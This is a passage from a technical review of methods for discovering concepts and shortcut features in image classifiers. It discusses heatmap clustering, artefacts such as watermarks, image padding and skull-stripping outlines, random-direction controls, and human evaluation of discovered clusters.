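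Using CLIP's features improves detection but makes faithfulness harder to establish. The direction w lies in CLIP's feature space, and the classifier never computes CLIP features. Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure requires a direction in the network's own activations, so it doesn't apply to w. The SVM shows only that the classifier's mistakes follow a pattern in CLIP's features.

Suppose the age classifier treats lipstick as a sign of youth. Most of the old people it misclassified would be women, and if CLIP separates men from women more cleanly than it separates faces with and without lipstick, the SVM would return a gender direction. Gender would be a meaningful concept and would predict the mistakes well, but the classifier wouldn't be using it. An analyst could discover this by comparing the classifier's accuracy on old women with and without lipstick. If CLIP barely encodes a pattern,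 however, the SVM will miss it no matter how heavily the classifier relies on it, and the method itself offers no way to find it.

### Eight exceptions in 400 images

The groups in the CelebA test were large. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, worked with much less data, as a hospital might have to. They mainly compared ways of correcting a biased network. Most of these methods require labels that mark which images contain the spurious feature, so they ran such methods twice, once with the true labels and once with labels obtained by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy.

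They used five data sets, each with two classes.

| Data set | What the network should use | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether the person smiles | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether the person is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour cast, which depends on the hospital |
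| Follicles | Layers of cells around an egg cell | Size of the follicle |

For every dataset except Follicles, they made versions with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the class 98% of the time, so each class had 392 training images that followed the pattern and 8 that did not. The validation set had only 2 exceptions per class.

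Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with severe imbalance. The first problem appeared on CelebA Blond, where a network can recognise gender from beards, make-up, hairstyles, eyebrows and the shape of the chin. The heatmaps therefore have no single place to highlight and don't fall into clear groups. SpRAy did better on handwritten zeros, a far easier case with one simple feature and two groups of equal size. The researchers coloured half of the zeros red and left the rest white, and SpRAy produced two distinct clusters, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

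Imbalance would cause trouble for spectral clustering. Each class had 490 typical images and 10 exceptions across the training and validation sets. If a graph connects each heatmap to its 20 nearest neighbours, an exception can connect to only nine other exceptions, so at least 11 of its links lead to typical images and tie the two groups together. A similarity function that falls quickly with distance can weaken these links, but only if the heatmaps of the two groups differ sharply.

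A map of positions also can't separate features that overlap in the image. A colour cast, for example, covers the whole image, including the cells that show cancer. Delzer and Bender recommend computing the relevance at a deeper layer, where different channels may respond to colour and to cell structure. This is close to clustering the highlighted features instead of the maps.

The watermark data also show that the ReLU in Grad-CAM would discard evidence against a class. Every face had a watermark, which was usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. In one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the watermark counted against it. Grad-CAM for "not smiling" would set the watermark's negative contribution to zero, so an analyst would see the mouth highlighted and might conclude that the network was working as intended.

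An SVM trained to predict mistakes would probably do no better, because two exceptions per class in the validation set would give it almost nothing to learn from. It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked, since accuracy on a group of two can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that the most consistent correction method used no group labels. It edits images until the network's prediction changes, then has a person or a more reliable model judge whether the true class has changed too. When data are this scarce, a few such judgements may be more useful than an automatic clustering.

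### When the planted pattern hides another

Farquhar and colleagues planted distracting patterns, such as the words "Banana" and "Shed", which drew unsupervised probes away from the sentiment of film reviews. They trained each kind of probe 50 times, changing only the random seed. With the added words, the results of the consistency-trained probes split into two groups, and a substantial number of these probes identified which word had been added with 100% accuracy. The same data and objective therefore led to different concepts depending on the seed, which an analyst who trained only one probe would not have seen.

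Their later tests used subtler patterns. When the prompts stated the character Alice's opinion of each review, a model trained to follow instructions was less easily distracted, and the result was similarly clear only when she repeated the opinion several times. In another test, the task was to classify the topic of a text. Every prompt contained the same general description of Alice, and her opinion had to be inferred. Almost half of the consistency-trained probes learned Alice's opinion on texts about companies, but they did relatively well on other texts.

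Farquhar and colleagues planted a pattern in the prompts, and k-means found it without labels for it. They conclude that these methods don't discover knowledge, which follows because the methods were supposed to separate true answers from false ones. But the same experiments are successful planted tests for someone who has no particular concept in mind and wants to know what a model represents.

Stopping at the first pattern can miss other concepts that the model represents. A plot of the three directions in which the activations varied most showed two main groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, with positive and negative reviews forming smaller groups inside them. The model had represented sentiment less prominently, but repeating the clustering within each main group would probably have recovered it. In the pipeline with SVMs, this would mean removing the first direction from the features,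 or splitting the data along it, before looking for another pseudo-label.

These experiments also used a probe trained on the true labels as a ceiling and a probe with random weights as a floor. The floor is needed because researchers report the better of an unsupervised probe's two possible accuracies, so a useless probe that is right 40% of the time is credited with 60%. If that score were compared with 50%, the probe would seem to have learned something.

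### Random directions in place of concepts

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a common way to judge a set of concepts, checking whether they are enough to reproduce a network's predictions, is a poor test. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for concepts such as "yellow belly" and "black crown", and a final classifier predicts the image's class from those scores alone. The post-hoc kind adds this step to an already trained network, computing the scores as weighted sums of the network's activations. People or language models name the concepts in advance, so this isn't unsupervised discovery, but researchers could evaluate discovered directions in the same way.

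As a control, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions with random ones on four data sets, including photographs of birds and CIFAR-100. They drew each weight from a bell curve, scaled each direction to length 1, and trained only the final classifier. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of the original network. At the same number of directions, the meaningful concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy.

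The explanation is that the final classifier can undo the random step. Take a layer with two activations, a₁ and a₂, and a class score of a₁ + a₂. Suppose the random directions give the scores

r₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂  and  r₂ = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂

Then 1.4r₁ + 0.2r₂ = a₁ + a₂ for every image, so the classifier recovers the network's output from two meaningless "concepts". For activations of 1 and 2, r₁ is 2.2 and r₂ is −0.4, which gives a class score of 3.08 − 0.08 = 3.

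A real layer has many more activations, but they may vary in fewer directions than their number suggests. If the activations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random directions determine them completely with probability 1. An image's activations are then a = Uz, where z holds the image's m coordinates in the subspace, and its random scores are Pa = PUz. With m random directions, PU is almost certain to be invertible, so the scores determine z and therefore a. With more than m directions, the scores still determine z. If the activations lie on a curved surface, the number of directions needed to roughly preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with the number of activations.

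This argument applies to evaluations that combine many scores. It is weaker when each concept has to predict an attribute on its own, as in Cornet and colleagues' comparison, because a single random direction can't reconstruct the activations. Random directions would still be a useful control there, since a few out of thousands will match some attribute by chance.

### A correct answer from the wrong concepts

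Random directions show that accurate predictions don't require meaningful concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict accurately when its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. They used Elements, an artificial data set of simple objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They trained concept directions on different images and labels, then tried two final classifiers. One learned from the concept scores, while the other applied the correct rule, in which "red", "striped" and "square" had to lead to "red striped square". Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

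| Training images and concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

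The learned classifier was almost perfect in every case because it could use whatever information the scores contained, even when the score for "striped" no longer tracked stripes. The correct rule could not adapt in this way, so it revealed the problem. The directions had been 98% accurate on the abstract patterns themselves, but the second row shows that a concept learned from one collection of pictures may not work on another.

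Random label noise did little damage, while the errors of the image models did a lot. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this with a formula. Let c be the true concept label of an image, c̃ the pseudo-label and f(x) the activations. A linear classifier trained on the pseudo-labels is also the best one for the true labels if, averaged over all images,

(c̃ − c) f(x) = 0

for every activation. If the mistakes are unrelated to the activations, they tend to cancel. If a labeller says "boat" whenever it sees water, the mistakes go along with the activations for water, and the classifier learns water. The formula covers common losses such as that of logistic regression. It doesn't strictly apply to an SVM's loss, but the same thing can go wrong.

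An SVM is especially likely to learn labeling mistakes when its pseudo-labels come from clustering. An image's cluster depends entirely on its features, so mismatches between the cluster and the analyst's intended concept are concentrated in particular parts of feature space. Suppose k-means groups most striped animals with a few spotted ones that have similar activations. The SVM will learn to include those spotted animals, however many images are collected, and its held-out accuracy will be high because the held-out pseudo-labels contain the same mistakes.

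The researchers also propose measuring the correlation between the labelling errors and the activations. On Elements, this correlation averaged 0.142 for the object detector, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. The detector scored best, but its concepts did worst with the correct rule. These differences are too small to support a ranking, and the measure needs true labels for the concepts, which someone exploring unknown concepts won't have.

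### Controls with untrained networks

Controls that use random directions keep the trained network, as did Korznikov and colleagues' control, which froze parts of a sparse autoencoder. A stricter control gives the network itself random weights and runs the whole discovery method on its activations. Any concept the method then finds can't be something the network has learned.

Some concepts would probably appear even in a network with random weights. Random weights mix up the information in an image without destroying all of it, so images with similar pixels tend to get similar activations. Photographs with a bright blue sky might form a cluster, and an SVM could accurately predict which held-out photographs belong to it. People would recognise this candidate concept at once, but it would come from the photographs, not from training.

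For the pipeline, the control would mean repeating all six steps on the same images with a network of the same design but random weights. One could compare how many candidates pass the accuracy threshold in each network, but the counts could be equal even if the concepts were different. It would be more informative to check, for each candidate from the trained network, whether the untrained network has a cluster containing mostly the same images. A close match suggests that the grouping depends little on training. The control can't establish whether a candidate is faithful, because the trained network might still use a grouping that existed before training. For example, a classifier can rely on blue skies that were already easy to detect.

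### Simple, strong and single

Most planted patterns are easier to find than the biases people worry about. "Banana" and "Shed" divided the prompts exactly in half. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric data, the spurious feature agreed with the class 98% of the time. The link was weaker in their Follicles data, which they left as collected, where 83% of the immature follicles were small and 80% of the growing ones were large. A method that works at 98% agreement may still fail at 80%, although the weaker link also leaves more exceptions to learn from.

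Jain and colleagues also tried a weaker, natural case by training a network on the original CelebA images. Women made up 39.5% of the old faces but 55.0% of the network's mistakes on them, and men made up 31.6% of the young faces but 57.1% of the mistakes. The SVMs again picked out these hard groups, old women and young men, more than the network's confidence did. This is encouraging, though the researchers already knew which attribute to check.

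Tests also tend to plant only one pattern at a time. Delzer and Bender considered a single spurious feature in each data set and reduced continuous features, such as brightness, to two values. A real network might rely a little on each of the background, the lighting and the camera, with each feature compensating when another is absent. An SVM trained on the network's mistakes could then return a mixture of all three. There are theoretical reasons to expect this, but a test with one planted feature can't detect it.

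Planting a concept also tests only whether a method finds that concept, not whether its other candidates are real. If a method returns 20 candidates and one matches the planted watermark, some of the other 19 may be real patterns that nobody planted, like the tenches in odd positions, and others may be accidents of the clustering.

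## Unexpected concepts found in real models and data sets

Researchers have also applied heatmap clustering and related methods to networks and data sets without deliberately planted patterns. Because they have no known answer to compare against, they usually test a suspicious pattern by adding it to images or removing it and checking whether the model's output changes.

### Source tags in pictures of horses

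The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network pretrained on ImageNet with a classifier that summarised local image patterns in a long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and applied a linear SVM for each class. Here the SVM is the model under study rather than a tool for studying another model, so a heatmap of its score explains the model directly.

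The SVM and the network were about equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures containing the object above the others. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the SVM's often highlighted the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag at the bottom because they came from the same online collection.

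SpRAy, the heatmap clustering procedure, divided the SVM's horse heatmaps into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding surroundings, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves, or the network's heatmaps, the eigenvalues indicated only one group. The tag groups therefore reflected how the SVM used the pictures rather than their overall appearance. The researchers got similar results with heatmaps shrunk to sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

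Editing the tag out of a horse picture stopped the SVM from recognising the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow made the SVM classify it as a horse. Across the test set, the SVM recognised a considerably larger share of horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

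Heatmaps can reveal differences between classifiers that a comparison of accuracy misses. Both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the SVM used the hurdles. The network responded to the horses themselves, which were often facing the camera in mid-jump.

The researchers already knew about the source tag from inspecting individual heatmaps, so the horse result shows only that SpRAy's clustering can recover a known artefact.

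### Padding around aeroplanes

The aeroplane result was new, as the researchers had noticed nothing odd about this class when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. Unusually large gaps among the smallest eigenvalues led them to examine it again, and they found a small cluster in which the network responded to the top and bottom edges of the image.

The cause was padding added during routine data preparation. The network takes square inputs, so the researchers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by repeating the border pixels. For a plane in a clear sky, this adds smooth blue strips above and below the picture.

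The aeroplane pictures were made square in five other ways to test whether the network used these strips: by mirroring the picture at its edges, cropping it, or filling the space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most and sky blue least, as expected if the network relied on smooth, sky-like borders. In pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score. Plain padding had a larger effect at the top and bottom of wide pictures than at the sides of tall ones.

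The network therefore used the padding, although it relied mainly on the aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the network might raise many false alarms if connected to a camera pointed at the sky.

The SVM also recognised aeroplanes partly by smooth background in the upper part of the picture, especially the top left. This pattern was less apparent in the eigenvalues, and the researchers noticed it in a two-dimensional plot of the heatmaps.

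### Artefacts in ImageNet

Anders and colleagues searched for similar problems in VGG16, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They ranked the classes by how well their heatmap clusters separated and then looked at the most distinct clusters. Some of their findings were as follows:

| Class | Pattern found |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, and another watermark in the bottom right corner |
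| Mountain bike | A grey border with a watermark |
| Stole | The heads of mannequins wearing the stoles |
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn laptop with different patterns on its lid |
| Swimming trunks | Bare male upper bodies |

A well-separated cluster is not necessarily an artefact, and the researchers could tell only by looking at its examples. For swimming trunks, they clustered heatmaps over the activations of the intermediate layer where the class separated best. Of the 32 clusters, the two that contributed most to the separation showed ordinary examples of swimming trunks, and the third-largest contributor showed male bodies.

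It can also be unclear what counts as an artefact. Anders and colleagues treat a recurring pattern of puzzle pieces in the class "jigsaw puzzle" as one, but note that nothing else identifies many of the images as jigsaw puzzles. A network that did not use the pattern would arguably be worse at the task.

The researchers checked the ranking by inspecting 103 of the 1,000 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest separation scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, classes with artefacts tended to score higher than classes without them. Among the random classes and the bottom 20, the ranking was essentially no better than chance, which the researchers attribute to the small number of artefacts there. They conclude that a high score is an excellent indicator of an artefact, but that a low score doesn't rule one out. The evidence that a high score indicates an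 artefact is limited, since it depends on 20 classes and the researchers' own judgement of what each class should look like.

### Trying to remove the artefacts' influence

Anders and colleagues added the artefact to images from every class instead of deleting the images that contained it, which would also have removed useful examples of the class. The artefact therefore no longer indicated any particular class. They continued training the network on 100 of the classes, then pasted the artefact into all the validation images and compared the network with one that had received the same extra training without added artefacts.

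The results were mixed. The method clearly helped with the Chinese characters on cartons. With the puzzle pattern, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the treated network still reached about 50%. The improvement for mannequin heads was slight. The garbage truck watermark left almost no room for improvement because pasting it into every image barely affected either network.

The watermark was prominent in the heatmaps for garbage trucks, but it rarely made the network misclassify other images. A feature's prominence in heatmaps therefore doesn't show that it will often change the classification on its own. The watermark could still have raised the garbage truck score slightly, or mattered only in pictures that also showed a truck.

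The researchers' other correction, which uses the direction of an SVM trained to detect the artefact, needs no retraining. If v is that direction scaled to length 1 and z is the average activation of the clean images, each activation x becomes

x′ = x − (v · x − v · z)v

This gives every image the same value along v. If clean images average 1 along v and a watermarked image has a value of 5, the correction moves that image back by 4 along v. The correction assumes that all other concepts lie at right angles to v. If a useful concept partly shares that direction, the correction removes some of it too.

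### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's classifiers

Watermarks are easy to recognise as irrelevant, but irrelevant features in medical images can be harder to identify. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used 990 brain scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it, matching the groups by age and sex. Researchers often prepare such scans by skull-stripping, which removes everything outside the brain. Tinauer and colleagues suspected that the sharp outline this leaves might give the network an unintended cue.

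They trained the same small network on eight versions of the scans. Four showed the whole head and four showed only the brain. In each set, one version kept the original grey values and the other three made every point black or white, using a low, middle or high brightness threshold. Thresholding removes the texture of the tissue but keeps its shape. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the network separated patients from controls, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

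| Version | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey values | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Low threshold | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Middle threshold | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| High threshold | 0.78 | 0.82 |

After skull-stripping, removing the texture made little difference. The low threshold keeps the most tissue inside the brain's outline and therefore the least internal detail, yet the network still scored 0.78 on these near-silhouettes, compared with 0.63 on whole heads at the same threshold. Consistent with this, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the boundary of the brain.

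The researchers had their hypothesis before they looked at any clusters, so spectral clustering had only a supporting role. Of the three versions they compared most closely, only the one using whole heads and the high threshold had heatmap clusters that matched the division between patients and controls. One cluster in that version also highlighted parts of the skull, which the researchers had not expected. This is the clustering result closest to a discovery, but the evidence for it is an averaged heatmap.

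Tinauer and colleagues call the reliance on brain outlines a Clever Hans effect. The comparison with the source tag seems too strong, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors already use brain volume as a marker. The outline may therefore contain real evidence of the disease, which skull-stripping makes easier to use.

Skull-stripping can make a classifier less reliable on new data. On scans from two Austrian studies, the accuracy of the network trained on skull-stripped grey scans fell from 81.6% to 72.9%. The network trained on whole grey scans scored 72.3%, slightly above its original 71.1%, so skull-stripping had lost nearly all of its advantage. Brain volumes after stripping differed systematically between the original and Austrian scans, which may explain the drop. It can't explain every failure, because accuracy on whole heads with the middle threshold also fell, from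 72.7% to 51.9%.

### Unusual training images

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) started from activations instead of heatmaps. They ran ImageNet's training images through Inception V3 and put the averaged channels of one layer into a matrix. Singular value decomposition of this matrix gave orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the activations varied along them.

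A direction with a lot of variation may have little effect on the output. For each class, Graziani and colleagues therefore multiplied each image's value along a direction by the rate at which the class score changed in that direction. They then ranked the directions by how many standard deviations the class's average product was above that of the other classes.

A highly ranked direction can still mix several concepts, so the researchers clustered the images with the highest values along it and used each cluster's average activation as a separate concept vector. The top direction for "police van", for example, responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' chests. Clustering split it into one vector for the graphics on police vans and another for dog fur. In a comparison of football with rugby, one concept highlighted the players' shirts and socks, which could mislead a network that is supposed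 to recognise the ball.

The directions were also used to flag training images with extreme values. These included a drawing of a weasel that the network classified as a comic book, a blurry safety pin, and a picture labelled "shovel" that also showed a lawn mower. Such images are worth checking, although the weasel drawing is not a mistake in the data set if its class is meant to include drawings.

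The numerical evidence is weak. The network correctly classified 90% of the flagged images and 93% of the rest. When random directions were used to flag images, its accuracy on them was 92%, only two points higher than with the discovered directions. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the method finds spurious features. The source tags helped the SVM classify horses correctly, so a successful search for tagged pictures would have found images that were classified with high accuracy.

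An experiment by Anders and colleagues suggests that looking for outlying activations may miss such features. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplanes in a training set and ranked the aeroplane images by how far their activations lay from the average along the direction of greatest variation. The ranking was barely better than chance at finding the patched images. A patched aeroplane still has the usual features of an aeroplane, so its activations needn't be unusual. When the researchers instead put the patch on other objects and labelled those as aeroplanes, the ranking found the patched images perfectly. Graziani and colleagues use more directions, which might help, but their method could have the same problem.

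### How much people still did

In each study, people had to recognise what the images had in common, but the software narrowed the search by different amounts. It helped most with the aeroplanes, where the eigenvalues singled out a class that the researchers had already inspected without success. The researchers still had to interpret the cluster, trace it to the padding and design the tests. On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues used the ranking to decide where to start, but they judged which clusters were artefacts themselves, and cut some of the watermarks out by hand to paste them into other images.

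Tinauer and colleagues came up with the main idea themselves and tested it mostly by changing the scans. Graziani and colleagues' software flagged individual images, which leave a person more to interpret than a cluster does. The problem is obvious when a hundred pictures share the same watermark, but a drawing, a blurry photograph and a doubtful label each need a separate explanation.

### Misses, false alarms and selection

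The aeroplane padding is the strongest of these cases because clustering found it, manual inspection had missed it, and changing the images confirmed that the network used it. This case proves that the method can find something real and new, but not how likely it is to work on another network.

Researchers can estimate how often a method misses artefacts only if they planted the artefacts themselves, because otherwise they can't know about all of them. They could measure the rate of false alarms more easily, by counting the clusters they inspected and how many of those turned out to be harmless. Anders and colleagues came closest when they checked 103 classes, but they counted classes with a visible artefact, whether or not the network was shown to use it.

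Published cases are also a selected sample, because a team that clusters its heatmaps and finds only expected concepts has little to report. If 50 teams tried SpRAy and three found an artefact, the published record could look much the same as if only three had tried and all had succeeded. Teams could make their results easier to judge by reporting every cluster they inspected, including those they dismissed.

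## Agreement with human labels and human judges

Researchers who searched real models for artefacts usually decided for themselves whether a cluster showed one thing. They can instead measure this by comparing a candidate concept with images that people have already annotated, or by asking people who know nothing about the method to use the candidate, for example to sort new images.

### Overlap with annotated images

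*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) matched the channels of image networks against Broden, a collection of images annotated with more than a thousand concepts. Most annotations mark the exact pixels that show an object, part or material.

For each channel, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the image and keep the area above that level as a mask. The score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the masks and the annotations share by the area that either of them covers. Suppose three images are divided into cells and some cells show a cat:

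| Image | Cells in mask | Cells labelled "cat" | Cells in both | Cells in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The IoU is 3/12 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues give each channel the label with the highest score and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04. That threshold is far above chance for small concepts, since a randomly placed mask covering 0.5% of positions would score only about 0.0025 for a concept of the same size. But it can rule out large concepts. If "sky" covered 20% of a fully annotated collection, a mask lying entirely in the sky could score at most 0.5/20 = 0.025. The same scoring works for an SVM's direction, with the weighted sum of the channels at each position in place of a single channel.

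To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed online workers the regions where a channel was most active and asked whether a phrase described them. The test included only channels that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect, and the researchers acknowledge that a recognisable concept will score badly if Broden lacks it. One channel that a person had described as "horizontal lines" received the label "crosswalk", the kind of error Räz warned about.

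Randomly rotating the last convolutional layer's 256 channels reduced the number of distinct concepts detected by 80%. The channels therefore match nameable concepts much better than random directions do. The later layers can be adjusted to undo the rotation exactly, so the number of detected concepts can fall this much without any change in the network's predictions.

### Searching for a better rotation

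If the channels match concepts better than a random rotation does, another rotation might match them better still. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) searches for one without labels. It assumes that a patch of a photograph usually shows few concepts. A patch of a red car shows "car" and "red", but not "plane", "sky" or "white". If every direction detected one concept, only a few would exceed their thresholds at any position. The method relies on this sparsity, which makes some axes distinguishable from their rotations, as the theory of identifiability predicts.

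Let x be the activations at one position and wᵢ a set of unit vectors at right angles to each other. The response of detector i is

yᵢ = σ((wᵢ · x − bᵢ)/Mᵢ)

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, bᵢ is the threshold and Mᵢ sets how gradual the step is. The method converts the responses into proportions qᵢ = yᵢ/Σⱼyⱼ and minimises their entropy, −Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, which is zero when one detector accounts for the whole response.

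Entropy ignores the size of the responses. The responses (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.09, 0.005, 0.005) both have an entropy of 0.57, although no detector responds strongly in the second case. The method therefore also minimises −Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ yᵢ, which is 0.57 for the first set and 3.89 for the second. Two further terms favour a wide margin, as in an SVM, and penalise detectors that respond at too few positions. Without the penalty on inactive detectors, a handful could cover every image while the rest stayed inactive. When it was removed, the directions' total overlap with the labels was lower than that of the original channels.

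Doumanoglou and colleagues use labels only after the search is over. They give each direction its best-matching Broden label on one set of images and measure the IoU on another. They summarise the results with two scores, which are defined as areas under curves but equal sums of IoUs. S¹ adds the IoUs of all the detectors, while S² adds only the best IoU for each distinct label. For example, two car detectors with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2 and a sky detector with 0.4 would give S¹ = 0.9 and S² = 0.7.

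The researchers compared their unsupervised directions with a supervised basis, built by training a linear classifier for each of 660 annotated objects and parts. In both networks tested, the unsupervised directions had a higher S¹ and a lower S² than the supervised basis. The researchers suggest that some concepts occupy several directions, which a supervised method with one classifier per concept can't capture. But duplicate directions also raise S¹, and in one of the networks even the original channels had a higher S¹ than the supervised basis. S² seems more relevant to discovery because it rewards finding different concepts, though the supervised basis had an advantage on it, with 660 directions to the unsupervised method's 512.

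Requiring right angles between directions suits concepts that vary independently, such as "car" and "red", but not ones that occur together, such as "car" and "car wheel". Doumanoglou and colleagues support the requirement by noting that the supervised directions were 86 or 88 degrees apart on average. This is weak support, because random directions in 512 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and the closest pair of supervised directions was only 45.5 degrees apart.

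### Tying the directions to the output

The 2023 search uses only the arrangement of the activations, so it may return directions that don't affect the network's predictions. In 2024, Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, added a loss that involves the classifier. If dᵢ = wᵢ · x − bᵢ is the amount by which the activations exceed threshold i, the method computes

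x′ = x − Σᵢ αᵢdᵢwᵢ

where αᵢ is close to 1 when dᵢ is clearly positive and close to 0 when it is clearly negative. This moves the activations back to the threshold for every concept detected. The loss is lowest when the network's prediction from the altered activations is as uncertain as possible. For instance, removing "person", "tree" and "bench" from a picture of a park should leave the network unable to identify the scene.

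The S² scores were as follows:

| Network and task | Original channels | 2023 method | With the classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, scenes | 18.26 | 28.39 | 31.53 |
| VGG16, objects | 11.86 | 11.69 | 12.11 |
| ResNet50, actions | 16.24 | 18.47 | 26.94 |

The gain was largest for the network trained to recognise actions, where the number of distinct actions detected rose from 73 to 120. It took 1,082 detectors to cover them, about nine per action. In the scene network, the number of distinct scenes rose from 110 to 135, while the number of distinct objects fell from 53 to 46. The loss seems to draw the directions towards the categories the network was trained to predict.

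These results depend partly on labels, because Doumanoglou and colleagues used Broden annotations to tune the settings for ResNet18 and VGG16. They reused the ResNet18 settings for ResNet50, so its 45.8% improvement depends less on labels. The loss removes all the detected concepts at once, so it can't show that any particular one matters.

A direction can match an annotation because it responds to something else, such as a background that usually accompanies the concept. Klotz (2026) addresses this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. A dictionary entry matched to "red wing" should respond when only the wing's colour changes. For autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 features, larger dictionaries could reduce agreement on this test, and moderate sizes did best.

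### Learning a cluster from examples

People can recognise a pattern that no data set has labelled. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) test this in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* by treating the annotator as a classifier. The annotator sees ten random images from a cluster and has to pick which of two new images belongs to it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

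The researchers tested clusters from two networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. SeLa learns features and clusters together. MoCo learns only features, so they applied k-means to them. Each method produced 3,000 clusters. To measure how well a cluster fits ImageNet's labels, they define its purity as

1 − H/log 1,000

where H is the entropy of the labels in the cluster. A cluster whose images all share a label has a purity of 1. A purity between 0.4 and 0.5 is what a cluster would have if it were spread evenly over some 32 to 63 labels.

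The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the SeLa clusters. Each figure comes from ten clusters and 600 answers. In the last column, annotators read a short description written by a person instead of seeing the ten examples.

| Purity | Examples, random alternative | Examples, alternative from nearest cluster | Written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
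| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 95.3 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 |

Clusters with a purity of 0.4 to 0.5 fit the labels poorly, yet annotators could tell their images from random ones with 94.2% accuracy, not far below the 99.0% for actual ImageNet classes. One recognisable cluster showed babies, but its most frequent label was "bassinet", so scoring clusters by their labels would have underrated it.

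The score fell to 60.0% when the alternative came from the nearest cluster in feature space. Assuming annotators guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it 88% of the time against random images and only 20% of the time against the nearest cluster. They had learned something true of the cluster but too broad to define it. For example, they might have learned "dogs on grass" when the algorithm had split such pictures between two clusters by a difference they didn't notice. They also didn't seem to share a mistaken rule, because their agreement dropped from 0.88 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

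Laina and colleagues attribute the drop to fragmentation. With three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels, neighbouring clusters often show the same thing, which would explain why even nearly pure clusters scored only 72.2%. A low score against a neighbour therefore gives little evidence that the two clusters are separate concepts, though the images may still have something in common. An analyst could merge the clusters and repeat the test.

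However, the 60.0% has no human benchmark, because the researchers didn't test ImageNet classes against their nearest neighbours with human annotators. Untrained annotators might also struggle to separate two similar breeds of dog.

On a measure of similarity between groupings, SeLa and MoCo scored 44.0 with each other, compared with 40.7 and 37.3 with ImageNet's labels. This suggests that the clusters are not specific to one algorithm. However, both models learned from the same photographs, so the shared groupings may partly reflect that collection.

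### When words replace the examples

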